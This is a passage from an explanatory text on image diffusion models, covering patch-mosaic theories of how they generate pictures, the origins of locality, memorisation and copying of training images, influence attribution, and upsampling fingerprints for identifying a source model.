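Picture borders complicate the formula because most convolutional networks treat the area outside the picture as zeros, so a patch with a row of exact zeros along its top must lie at the top edge. Kamb and Ganguli therefore compare edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the same edge, and corner patches only with those from the same corner. They also trained ResNets, a type of convolutional network, with filters that wrapped round from one side of the picture to the other. On handwritten digits, both the network and the formula then produced textures more often than recognisable digits, so the borders seem to help determine where a digit goes.

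### Mosaics in black and white

Kamb and Ganguli also proved that if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

A training set of one all-black and one all-white picture contains only two different 3×3 patches. Every finished pixel must therefore be pure black or pure white, and the closer patch is the one whose colour fills more of the nine positions. Under the theorem, each pixel must then have the majority colour of its own 3×3 patch.

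A vertical white stripe two pixels wide on a black background can appear in a finished picture. Each pixel in the stripe has a white column on one side and a black column on the other, so 6 of the 9 positions in its 3×3 patch are white, which the rule allows. The black pixels next to the stripe also have 6 of 9 positions in their own colour. A stripe one pixel wide can't appear, because only 3 of the 9 positions are white. A large white square with sharp corners can't appear either, because each corner pixel has only 4 white positions out of 9. The same square can appear if its four corner pixels are black.

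The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with their size. With a training set of two pictures, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million pictures that satisfy the rule on a 32×32 grid that wraps round at the edges. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses how generation begins for the same kind of two-valued data. A uniform grey picture is balanced between the two colours, and any small disturbance upsets that balance. A shift of the whole picture towards one colour grows fastest, but with local patches, broad, gently varying patterns grow nearly as fast. This is consistent with the separate black and white regions in the finished mosaics.

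### The theory against trained networks

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of network, a small U-Net and a ResNet, on four sets of images no larger than 32×32 pixels. The sets contained handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). The ResNet was a stack of eight convolutional layers with links that carry each layer's input past it. The researchers left out normalisation layers because these would have carried information across the whole image.

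They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise, 100 times for each collection, and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation in the network's picture that the formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the median r² for the formula and for the ideal score, which always produces a copy of a training picture.

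| Network | Prediction from | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Patches | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | Ideal score | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Patches | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| U-Net | Ideal score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The ideal score reaches an r² of 0.80 on clothing with the U-Net, so a high r² is easy to get there, probably because the pictures have plain backgrounds and similar outlines. The photographs are a harder test, and on them the patch formula scores at least 0.90, compared with about 0.4 for copies. In that comparison the networks took 150 denoising steps and the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20 steps, the medians fell to 0.90–0.94 for ResNets and 0.81–0.91 for U-Nets. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for why the longer runs match better.

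The U-Net's figure for faces comes from the LS machine because the equivariant version reached only 0.85. The U-Net's receptive field covers the whole 32×32 image, so its output at any pixel can depend on the distance to the borders, and in this collection eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places. The ResNet's receptive field is at most 17×17, so its output near the middle of the image can't depend on the borders. Its faces were less orderly, and the equivariant version predicted them better.

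The researchers also tried the formula on a ready-made U-Net with attention layers, which violate the assumption of locality. The median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. In the largest group of examples, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula produced a rougher mosaic with similar colours and layout. They describe the attention layers as carving objects out of the mosaic, which fits the pictures, but they leave a proper theory of attention to later work.

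### One setting taken from the network

Kamb and Ganguli took the formula's patch size from the trained networks. They measured how strongly each input pixel affected the centre of the output. The influential region was wide in the early, noisy steps and had shrunk to about 3×3 pixels by the last step. For each step, they ran the formula with a range of patch sizes and chose the one that brought its noise prediction closest to the network's.

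Kamb and Ganguli correctly count patch size as a single adjustable setting, but it has a separate value at every step. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which restates the theory, also treats patch size as an input the user must specify. Kamb and Ganguli say they can't yet predict the sizes, so their image predictions still depend partly on the network.

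They do give a reason why the patches shrink. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on fewer and fewer training patches of a given size. If the patches stayed large, each region would soon match a single training picture and the result would be a copy. Smaller patches have fewer pixels in which to differ, so several training patches can still have appreciable weight.

### Trousers with three legs

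The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The patch formula reproduced these faults from the same starting noise, so Kamb and Ganguli could look for the cause in the formula.

In roughly the last third of the process, the patch size is less than about 5 pixels. Two trouser legs are further apart than that, so a pixel in one leg has no effect on the next change to a pixel in the other. Wherever the earlier steps left a faint vertical band, the most similar training patches are pieces of trouser leg, so the formula sharpens the band into a leg, however many bands there are. Up close, trousers with three legs have the same kinds of fabric, edges and gaps as ordinary trousers, so the picture can satisfy the rule for a mosaic at every pixel.

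Using larger patches in the late steps could test this explanation, since they should let the legs affect each other, though at the risk of copying. The explanation is weaker for the extra fingers in pictures from large text-to-image models. Their attention layers link distant positions at every step, so a short range can't be the whole cause.

### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional design of the network, but their measurements don't entirely fit this explanation. The ResNet could use regions up to 17×17 and the U-Net could use the whole picture, yet both ended with patches of about 3×3. They suggest that a network may end up using the largest patches for which it can represent the score with the weights it has, and say this needs more work.

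Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the training pictures. Their evidence includes a much simpler denoiser, which can only take weighted sums of the noisy pixels. If the pixel values average 0, the best denoiser of this kind is

$$\hat y=\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}x$$

where Σ is the covariance of the training pixels, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Engineers know it as the Wiener filter. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The filter estimates the first clean pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the pixels were uncorrelated, these weights would be 0.5 and 0, so the neighbour counts only because of the correlation. When the noise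 variance falls to 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225. The neighbour's weight drops from about three quarters of the pixel's own weight to less than a third, the same kind of narrowing as in the trained networks, although the calculation involves no network.

In natural pictures, broad patterns are strong and fine ones are weak, roughly following a power law. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper about training robots, proves that this law makes the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, local if the statistics are the same in every part of the picture. Aligned portraits break this condition because the eyes are always in the same two places. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) reports that the Wiener filter is local on ordinary photographs but not on aligned faces. It also reports that when Lukoianov and colleagues made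 invisible changes to the training pictures, the pixels that most affected the trained network's output changed too. The network's design did not change, so this is strong evidence that the data have a role.

Other researchers have taken up this view. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) notes that the influential pixels can be nonlocal when the data's correlations are nonlocal, and that hiding parts of the training pictures changes those correlations. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also looks for the source of local denoising in the spatial structure of the data.

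Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither the training data nor locality is enough to predict a model's images. They trained several slightly different versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same noise. One difference was the number of pooling layers, which shrink the grid and so widen the receptive field.

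| Change to the U-Net | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None (3 pooling layers) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| 4 pooling layers | Mostly copies of training pictures |
| 2 pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Filters that wrap round the edges | Faces that ignore position in the picture |

All five versions learned from the same data, so the data's statistics alone can't explain the differences. The receptive field alone can't either, because the standard version and the last two in the table have the same receptive field and still made quite different pictures. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole picture. A network with 1,000 units in its hidden layers copied the 1,000 training faces, but networks with 500 or 100 units made new pictures, so a network doesn't have to be local to avoid copying.

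They explain this with proofs about simpler denoisers. A linear denoiser can only generate from a bell-curve distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, so two collections that share those statistics give the same results even if their pictures are very different. They trained a linear denoiser on faces, used it to generate a second collection, and trained another linear denoiser on that collection. From the same noise, the two denoisers produced very similar pictures. A denoiser built from polynomials of degree d depends only on averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. The design of a denoiser therefore determines which statistics of the data can affect its output.

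These results weaken the claim that a network's main job is to pick up the locality in its data. But they come from a training set of only 1,000 pictures, which are easy to memorise. A fourth pooling stage may also add weights, so the copying could be due to greater capacity as well as a wider receptive field. With more data, the design seems to matter less. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) cites work in which independently trained networks of different designs turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures, even when trained on separate halves of a dataset. Networks with attention also behaved this way, although they are not translation-equivariant. The most reasonable reading is that the data determine which pixels are useful for denoising, while the network's design and size determine how much of that information it can use and whether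 it can memorise the training pictures instead.

### One family of formulas

Niedoba and colleagues showed that the competing formulas are versions of one method. Each compares the noisy picture with stored pictures, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and averages. In the notation used above, the weight of a stored picture y is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\bigl(x_i-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i\bigr)^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

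where q_i sets how much pixel i counts in the comparison. If every q_i is 1, this is the ideal score. If q_i is 1 inside a square and 0 outside it, this is the LS machine. Lukoianov and colleagues set q_i to 1 wherever the Wiener filter's weight exceeds a threshold. A formula of this kind must also specify which output pixels each average supplies, and which stored pictures it uses. The ELS machine, for example, adds shifted copies of the training pictures.

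Every earlier version used only zeros and ones for q, so a pixel counted fully or not at all. Niedoba and colleagues allowed intermediate values and adjusted them until the formula's output was as close as possible to that of a trained network. They then compared the methods with a second trained network, using 1,000 shared starting noises. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | r² | Mean squared error (×100) |
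|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| LS machine | 0.58 | 7.17 |
| ELS machine | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| First trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

A negative r² means the prediction is worse than a flat picture of average colour. Two trained networks agree with an r² of 0.93, so most of a picture follows from the training data and the noise, and a good enough theory could in principle predict it. The best formula is still well short of that. Its pictures have the right broad layout but contain fine-grained faults and lack overall coherence.

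The ELS machine scores much lower here than the 0.90 or more that Kamb and Ganguli reported. They built their networks without attention or normalisation to suit the theory, whereas this network was an established design for making good pictures. The Wiener filter, which uses no patches, did better than the ELS machine, so an r² of around 0.7 is weak evidence that a network assembles patches. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical paper, relies on the 0.77 from the attention test to claim that attention doesn't replace the mixing of patches. The figure would support that claim only if methods without patches did clearly worse on the same network.

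The comparison also casts doubt on the role of equivariance. Adding shifted copies of the training pictures helped at low noise, where only fine texture remains to be settled, but not consistently at higher noise. Only mirror images and pictures made by another diffusion model helped at every noise level. The best method in the table uses those generated pictures and values of q fitted to a network, so it predicts better than the ELS machine but explains less about why the pictures look as they do.

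### Whether prediction opens the box

Kamb and Ganguli tested pictures of up to 32×32 pixels, and Niedoba and colleagues went up to 64×64, mostly with one subject in each picture. Some of the networks took a category label as input, but none took a text prompt. Stable Diffusion uses attention layers and normalisation, and works on a compressed code instead of pixels. Each of these conflicts with an assumption of the theory. The formulas are also slow to compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with up to 1,024 patches each, so without category labels the ELS machine has to compare every pixel's surroundings with as many as 51.2 million patches at every step.

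Within those limits, it's debatable whether the theory explains the networks or only imitates them. Kamb and Ganguli say that, apart from matching the patch sizes, they derived it from two assumptions, not from studying the insides of trained networks. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the network works the way the theory does. Rudin made the same objection to the journalists' model of COMPAS.

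The patch theory is in a stronger position than that model, at least for plain convolutional networks. It predicts individual pictures from noise that wasn't used to set the patch sizes, and it reproduces specific mistakes. People can also interpret its terms, since anyone can look at a patch. For these small networks, the formula comes close to providing what Creel calls functional transparency.

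The formula doesn't provide structural transparency, because it doesn't show how the weights carry out the procedure. The six inner layers of the ResNet have about 3.5 million weights, while the training pictures in CIFAR-10 contain 153.6 million pixel values. The network can't be storing every patch, so it must reach similar results by a more compact method, which the formula doesn't show. Someone who wants to remove a fault by switching off units would still need methods like those of Bau and colleagues. If a company changed the weights after training, a mismatch with the formula might show that something was different, but not what or where.

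Applying the theory also requires the complete training set, which many companies keep secret. Secret data would be as great an obstacle to an outsider as secret weights.

The ELS machine is a generator, and it resembles the interpretable generator that Rudin's bird classifier suggests. For any pixel at any step, a person could list the training patches with the most weight and the photographs they came from. But by the final steps the patches measure 3×3 pixels, and a patch of plain sky or skin that small may look much the same in thousands of photographs.

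## Tracing a generated image to training images

An artist who thinks a generator has used her work may mean that the generated picture copies all or part of one of hers, or that it is new but would have looked different if the company had left her work out of the training set. Anyone who has the training images can check for copying by comparing them with the generated picture. Researchers have been finding copies in the output of large diffusion models since 2022. Influence without copying is much harder to test, and some of the best evidence suggests that for many pictures no single training image made a noticeable difference.

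### What counts as a copy

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned from 160 million images. They measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

$$\ell(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where d is the number of values in a picture and each value lies between 0 and 1. A generated picture counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image, so it didn't count.

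Because copies are rare, the researchers used the captions they thought most likely to produce them, those of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, with different seeds. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 came out nearly the same, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared the pictures with the training set. They found 94 copies by the distance rule and 13 more by checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye. That is about one copied image for every 3,300 of these captions.

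Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used a looser definition in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* A picture replicates training data if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as those that training introduces. They generated 9,000 pictures from randomly chosen training captions and used a network built to detect copies to score each one against 12 million training images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, the level above which the researchers saw a lot of copying. The 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher.

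When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", Stable Diffusion drew the same sofa from the training set about a fifth of the time, with new art on the wall above it. A distance averaged over the whole picture can easily miss a copy like this. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes a related kind, the "template" copy, which keeps most of a training image but varies some part of it. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) argues that partial copying is the more general case and that the usual whole-picture scores detect it badly. A reported copying rate therefore means little without a definition of copying and the share of the training set that the researchers searched.

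### Duplicates and captions

The most obvious cause of copying is repetition in the training data. In the 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, training images that closely matched generated pictures appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a typical image. Most of the copies that Nasr and colleagues extracted came from images with at least 100 near-duplicates, but their search started from duplicated images, which partly explains the pattern.

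Removing duplicates from the training set reduces copying but does not eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million generated images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 training images and trained again, the new model still reproduced 986. Webster found that newer systems with de-duplicated training sets still produced template copies.

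In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 prompts written by real users to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training set had been partly de-duplicated. About 1,200 of the pictures (1.2%) scored above 0.5 for similarity to a training image, some only because of their simple textures. One user had asked for a flower made of fire, and the closest match was a training image whose caption described orchids. A user in that position can't tell from the prompt that the result may be a copy.

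The same researchers found that captions were a second cause of copying. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of images and changed only the captions. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Repeating images with the same caption each time increased copying, while varying the caption with each repeat reduced it. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory.

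The number of training images a generator reproduces also depends on its type. When each model generated a million pictures, two published diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 CIFAR-10 training images, and five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. Nasr and colleagues point out that a GAN's generator never receives a training image and learns only from the discriminator's output, whereas a diffusion model is trained to reconstruct the images themselves. The two types still tend to memorise the same pictures. A diffusion model that had memorised 1,280 images and a GAN that had memorised 361 had 244 in common, when about ten would be expected by chance, so something about those pictures must make them easy to memorise.

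### Isolated pictures

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, propose that the pictures at risk are those with few others like them. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen photograph falls within a certain distance of a given picture. With P training images, the chance that none of them falls that close is

$$(1-p)^P$$

If each training image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling near a given picture, a training set of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none near it, and a set of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. An ideally trained model can produce pictures that lie between training images that are close together, but around a training image with no neighbours it can produce only that image. Merger and Goldt prove that for very large pictures the change from one case to the other is abrupt and happens at different training set sizes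 for different pictures, so one model can produce both copies and new pictures.

They tested this with U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a celebrity portrait dataset. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For small pictures, this relative test is safer than a fixed distance threshold. When Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed threshold on CIFAR-10, almost everything it flagged was blue sky or green landscape.

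Memorisation rose steadily with an image's average distance to its ten nearest training images. Larger training sets reduced it first for images with many close neighbours. The models copied trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships, probably because many pictures of aeroplanes and ships have the same blue background. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without. Memorisation changed gradually rather than abruptly, which Merger and Goldt attribute mainly to the finite size of real pictures. They compared images pixel by pixel, so the result may not apply exactly to Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed codes.

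The theory fits the finding about duplicates, even though a picture that appears 100 times has 99 very close neighbours. Those neighbours are identical, so blending them gives the same picture, and they add weight to a single point. The theory also fits the finding about captions. Merger and Goldt suggest that a prompt narrows the set of training images that affect the output, so a very specific caption can isolate a picture that would otherwise have many neighbours.

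### The stage at which copying happens

In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) identified where in the denoising run memorisation occurs. They used one model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which copied training images in 92.2% of cases, and another trained on all 50,000, which never did. They then generated images using one model for most of the run and the other for a limited range of noise levels.

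| Range of noise in which the models change places | Copying model, with the other model in this range | Non-copying model, with the other model in this range |
|---|---|---|
| High (above 8.4) | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium (0.14 to 8.4) | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Low (below 0.14) | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Whether the network copied training images depended entirely on the middle range of noise levels. At high noise, a noisy picture could have come from any of hundreds of training images, so the best prediction is a blurred average. At low noise, the network trains only on pictures very close to each training image, and elsewhere it just removes noise. In between, a noisy picture can be matched to one training image, and training covers a wide enough area around that image for the network to learn the match. The researchers report that training the network less in this range substantially reduces copying while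 preserving quality. They used 256 pictures per condition and small models without prompts, so the boundaries between these ranges would probably differ in Stable Diffusion.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Influence is the change in the output if a training image had been left out. Let θ be the weights after training on everything, and θ₋z the weights after training on everything except image z. For a generated picture x, researchers often measure

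$$I(z,x)=L(x;\theta_{-z})-L(x;\theta)$$

where L is the model's average error when it removes noise from x. A positive value means that the model is worse at x without z. Another option is to run both models from the same noise and compare the two pictures.

Retraining without a training image z is the reference test for its influence because it actually leaves z out, while every other method estimates what would have happened. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Distinguishing z's effect from this variation takes several runs with z and several without.

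Retraining a large model without each training image in turn is too expensive. Nasr and colleagues estimate that training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. At $1 million a run, leaving out each of Stable Diffusion's 160 million images in turn would cost $160 trillion. A cheaper method trains a few hundred models on random subsets of the images and compares the models trained on a given image with the rest. Researchers have done this with smaller networks, but Nasr and colleagues judged it infeasible for a large diffusion model.

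Leaving out one image can also give a misleading answer. Suppose a photograph appears 100 times in the training set and the model reproduces it. Removing one of the 100 changes almost nothing, so the measured influence of each is near zero. A fair test has to remove all the duplicates together, and a test of an artist's influence has to remove all her pictures. There are far more possible groups than images.

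### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of an omission from the trained model alone. Take the simplest possible model, one that learns the average of its data. With the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, it learns 5. Without the 10 it would learn 3.75, a change of −1.25. The influence function takes the pull that the 10 exerts on the average and divides it by the number of data points, (5 − 10)/5 = −1. The estimate is rough for five numbers and very accurate for 100,000. For a network with n training images it becomes

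$$I(z,x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change if each weight increased slightly, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, which is at best roughly true of a deep network. H is also far too big to store in full, with about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries for Stable Diffusion's 890 million weights.

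TRAK, a method from 2023, avoids the huge table by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to a few thousand numbers. This random projection roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, so the shrunken versions can still be compared. TRAK replaces H with a small table built from the shrunken gradients and averages the scores over several trained models to reduce noise. It still requires computing a gradient for every training image.

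Attribution by unlearning uses a symmetry in the influence formula, which gives the same value if the generated image x and a training image z are swapped. Researchers make the model unlearn x by adjusting the weights so that it gets worse at x, with a penalty for disturbing everything else. They then check which training images it has also become worse at. This requires unlearning one image and making one pass over the training set, rather than removing each of 160 million training images in turn and testing the effect on x. The result is approximate because the symmetry holds only for small changes and the unlearning may damage knowledge unrelated to x.

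Researchers check such a method by training many models on random subsets of the training images, using the method's scores to predict how the models will rank by performance on a given picture, and comparing the predicted ranking with the real one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means the scores don't help predict the ranking. The check requires the retraining that these methods are meant to avoid, so it is practical only for small models. Good agreement on small models is some reason to trust a method, but it doesn't establish that the method works for a network with 890 million weights.

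An outsider studying a commercial service can use retrieval by similarity, but not influence functions, TRAK or unlearning, which all need the model's weights. Aivalis, in *Towards Interpretable Generative AI via Search and Knowledge Graphs*, describes a system that finds training images whose captions share words with the prompt, then ranks them by how much they look like the generated picture. To test it, Aivalis trained a small model on 44,000 fashion items. Removing the top-ranked images from the training data changed the generated pictures significantly, which Aivalis takes as confirmation that the system had found true contributors. But there is no figure for agreement with retraining, and the changes would be more convincing next to those from removing the same number of other images. For Stable Diffusion, Aivalis used images from the web in place of the training set. The system found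 very similar images, but the model may never have been trained on them.

### Two models with no photographs in common

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* gives the strongest reason to separate resemblance from influence. The researchers removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs, trained pairs of U-Nets on two sets with no image in common, and started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks copied their training images, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000 each, they produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble anyone in either set.

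Each photograph had 80×80 pixels, so 1,000 photographs contain 6.4 million pixels, close to the 7.6 million weights in each network, while 100,000 contain 640 million. A network that has far fewer weights than its training set has pixels can't store the set and has to learn what the photographs share. Networks trained on 100,000 photographs removed noise from unfamiliar faces just as well as from the faces they had trained on.

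"The same noise" here includes both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the researchers' sampler adds at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran the published models and varied each source of noise separately. They compared the pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for pictures that match except for brightness scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.91 when two runs shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. Changing the starting noise while keeping the added noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. Which face appears therefore depends heavily on the added noise, which is random and doesn't come from any photograph.

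In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026), the same result appeared in both U-Nets and transformers. Each architecture was trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. With a deterministic sampler and the same starting noise, models trained on different sets made pictures that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. Much of this agreement comes from the averages and covariances of the pixels, which are almost the same in any two large random samples of the same data. A linear denoiser, which can use only these statistics, made nearly identical pictures when trained on either set. Models trained on sets with different statistics agreed much less.

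The agreement also weakens in fine detail. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces produced diverging outputs when they denoised the same slightly noisy pictures. The particular training photographs may therefore still affect a picture's fine detail, even though they barely influence its overall form.

A single photograph can have almost no influence on pictures like these faces. If replacing all 100,000 photographs leaves a face nearly unchanged, leaving out one is very unlikely to change it more. Similarly, removing someone 20 cm taller than average from a group of 100,000 people lowers the average height by only 0.0002 cm, and a separate group of 100,000 would have nearly the same average, even though the average is calculated entirely from individual heights.

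This is a problem for similarity retrieval. Suppose someone generates a face with the first network and searches the photographs that only the second network trained on. The search will return some very similar faces, but none of them can have influenced the generated image. A retrieval system that reports influences should score images the model never trained on lower than comparable images it did train on. Attribution scores have a related problem, because a ranking always has a top ten, even when the 100,000 influences being ranked are all tiny and nearly equal.

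### "This image came from that artist"

The claim that a generated image derives from an artist's picture can be well supported when the two nearly match and the picture was in the training set. Models trained on separate sets agree only on what those sets have in common, so a detailed match with one particular work is very hard to explain unless that work or a duplicate of it was in the training set. The generated image should also be much closer to that work than to the next most similar training image, since plain backgrounds and common subjects produce resemblances by themselves.

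When a generated image is new and the prompt doesn't mention a particular artist, a claim that the image came from her work is usually too strong. It may resemble her work because it resembles the work of many people who paint similar subjects, and a model trained without her pictures might have made almost the same image. Only retraining the model without her pictures, or a method checked against such retraining, could support a claim of influence here.

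The separate-halves experiments are weak evidence about prompts that name her. Their models took no text and mostly drew faces, and they agreed much better when the two training sets had nearly identical statistics. An artist's captioned works are few, distinctive and tied to her name. If they were all in one half, the network trained on the other half could learn what her name refers to only from imitations with her name in the caption. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts with the names of about 20 classical and contemporary artists and the titles of paintings. The model often reproduced known paintings, with varying accuracy, and it often copied the style even where it didn't copy the content. Removing all of an artist's works would probably change such pictures a great deal, although removing any one of them might not.

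Each picture had almost no influence, but a company can't use this to argue that it didn't need the pictures. Together, the 100,000 photographs determined what the network's faces look like, and without any photographs it would have produced only noise. It is a separate legal question whether a network that can reproduce an image contains a copy of it.

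## Identifying which model made an image

Finding out which model made an image is often easier than finding out which training photographs influenced it. A classifier trained on labelled images from several generators can often identify the source of a new image, so nobody has to understand the generator. Some of the evidence comes from regular patterns that convolutional upsampling leaves in the output.

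### Patterns left by upsampling

Radford and colleagues used "fractionally-strided" convolution, also called transposed convolution, which inserts zeros and fills the gaps with a trained filter. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) point out in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that nearest-neighbour upsampling, which repeats each value, is the same procedure with a fixed filter.

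Inserting zeros into a row of uniform grey, 1, 1, 1, 1, gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A filter with weights (1, 1, 1) then outputs 1 when centred on a 1, because both neighbours are zeros, and 2 when centred on a zero, because both neighbours are 1s. Away from the ends, the row is now 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels are four times as bright as others, which produces a faint checkerboard.

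*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) attributes the checkerboards in pictures from many early generators to this uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the enlargement factor. Training could in theory remove the checkerboards. With weights (w₁, w₂, w₃), the output for a uniform row alternates between w₂ and w₁ + w₃, so a filter such as (0.5, 1, 0.5) gives an even result. In practice, networks had difficulty balancing all their filters this way, and even filters of width four, which overlap evenly, often learned uneven weights. The pattern also appeared in generators with random weights, before any training. Repeating pixels and then applying an ordinary convolution instead removed the checkerboards.

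Repeating pixels leaves a subtler trace, which shows up in the frequency spectrum. The spectrum lists how strongly a row of N values contains each rate of repetition k, from slow changes to flicker between neighbouring pixels:

$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-i2\pi kn/N}$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that inserting zeros copies this spectrum. The new row has 2N values, and since e^(−i2πn) equals 1 for every whole number n,

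$$X'(k+N)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-i2\pi kn/N}\,e^{-i2\pi n}=X(k)$$

For example, the row 4, 2, 0, 2 has the spectrum 8, 4, 0, 4. Inserting a zero after each value repeats the spectrum, giving 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4. The first 8 is the total brightness, and the second is a flicker of the same strength between neighbouring pixels. Repeating each value instead gives the row 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, whose spectrum has strengths 16, 7.4, 0, 3.1, 0, 3.1, 0, 7.4. This removes the flicker, but the small steps between repeated values produce the two entries of 3.1, which would be zero in a smooth enlargement of the same wave. In the spectrum of a face made by a GAN with two upsampling stages, Zhang and colleagues found bright spots a quarter and three quarters of the way along each axis.

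Later experiments confirmed that the upsampling method matters. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found too much fine detail in the spectra after transposed convolutions and too little after interpolation. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of StyleGAN trained with different upsampling and found weaker traces with larger smoothing filters. But *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reports that filters can learn to compensate if training also penalises errors in the spectrum. Developers can therefore reduce these traces, so their absence doesn't show that a picture is a photograph.

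### From traces to fingerprints

Zhang and colleagues used image spectra to distinguish real pictures from GAN output. A classifier trained on the pixels of real and fake horses averaged 81.2% accuracy over 14 kinds of picture, and one trained on their spectra averaged 92.9%. They also built a network that had the layout of a GAN generator but only reproduced its input. A classifier trained on the spectra of real horses and these reproductions, without any images from the GAN being detected, averaged 94.0%. The same method reached only 72.4% when trained on winter landscapes.

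Two models with the same upsampling layers may leave similar traces, so identifying the model requires a more specific trace. Yu, Davis and Fritz reported in 2019 that GANs leave fingerprints that differ with the architecture, the training set and even the initialisation seed. A fingerprint is any statistical pattern that is stable across one model's images and differs from other models' patterns. It resembles the sensor noise that forensic analysts use to match a photograph to a camera.

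### Classifiers that name the source

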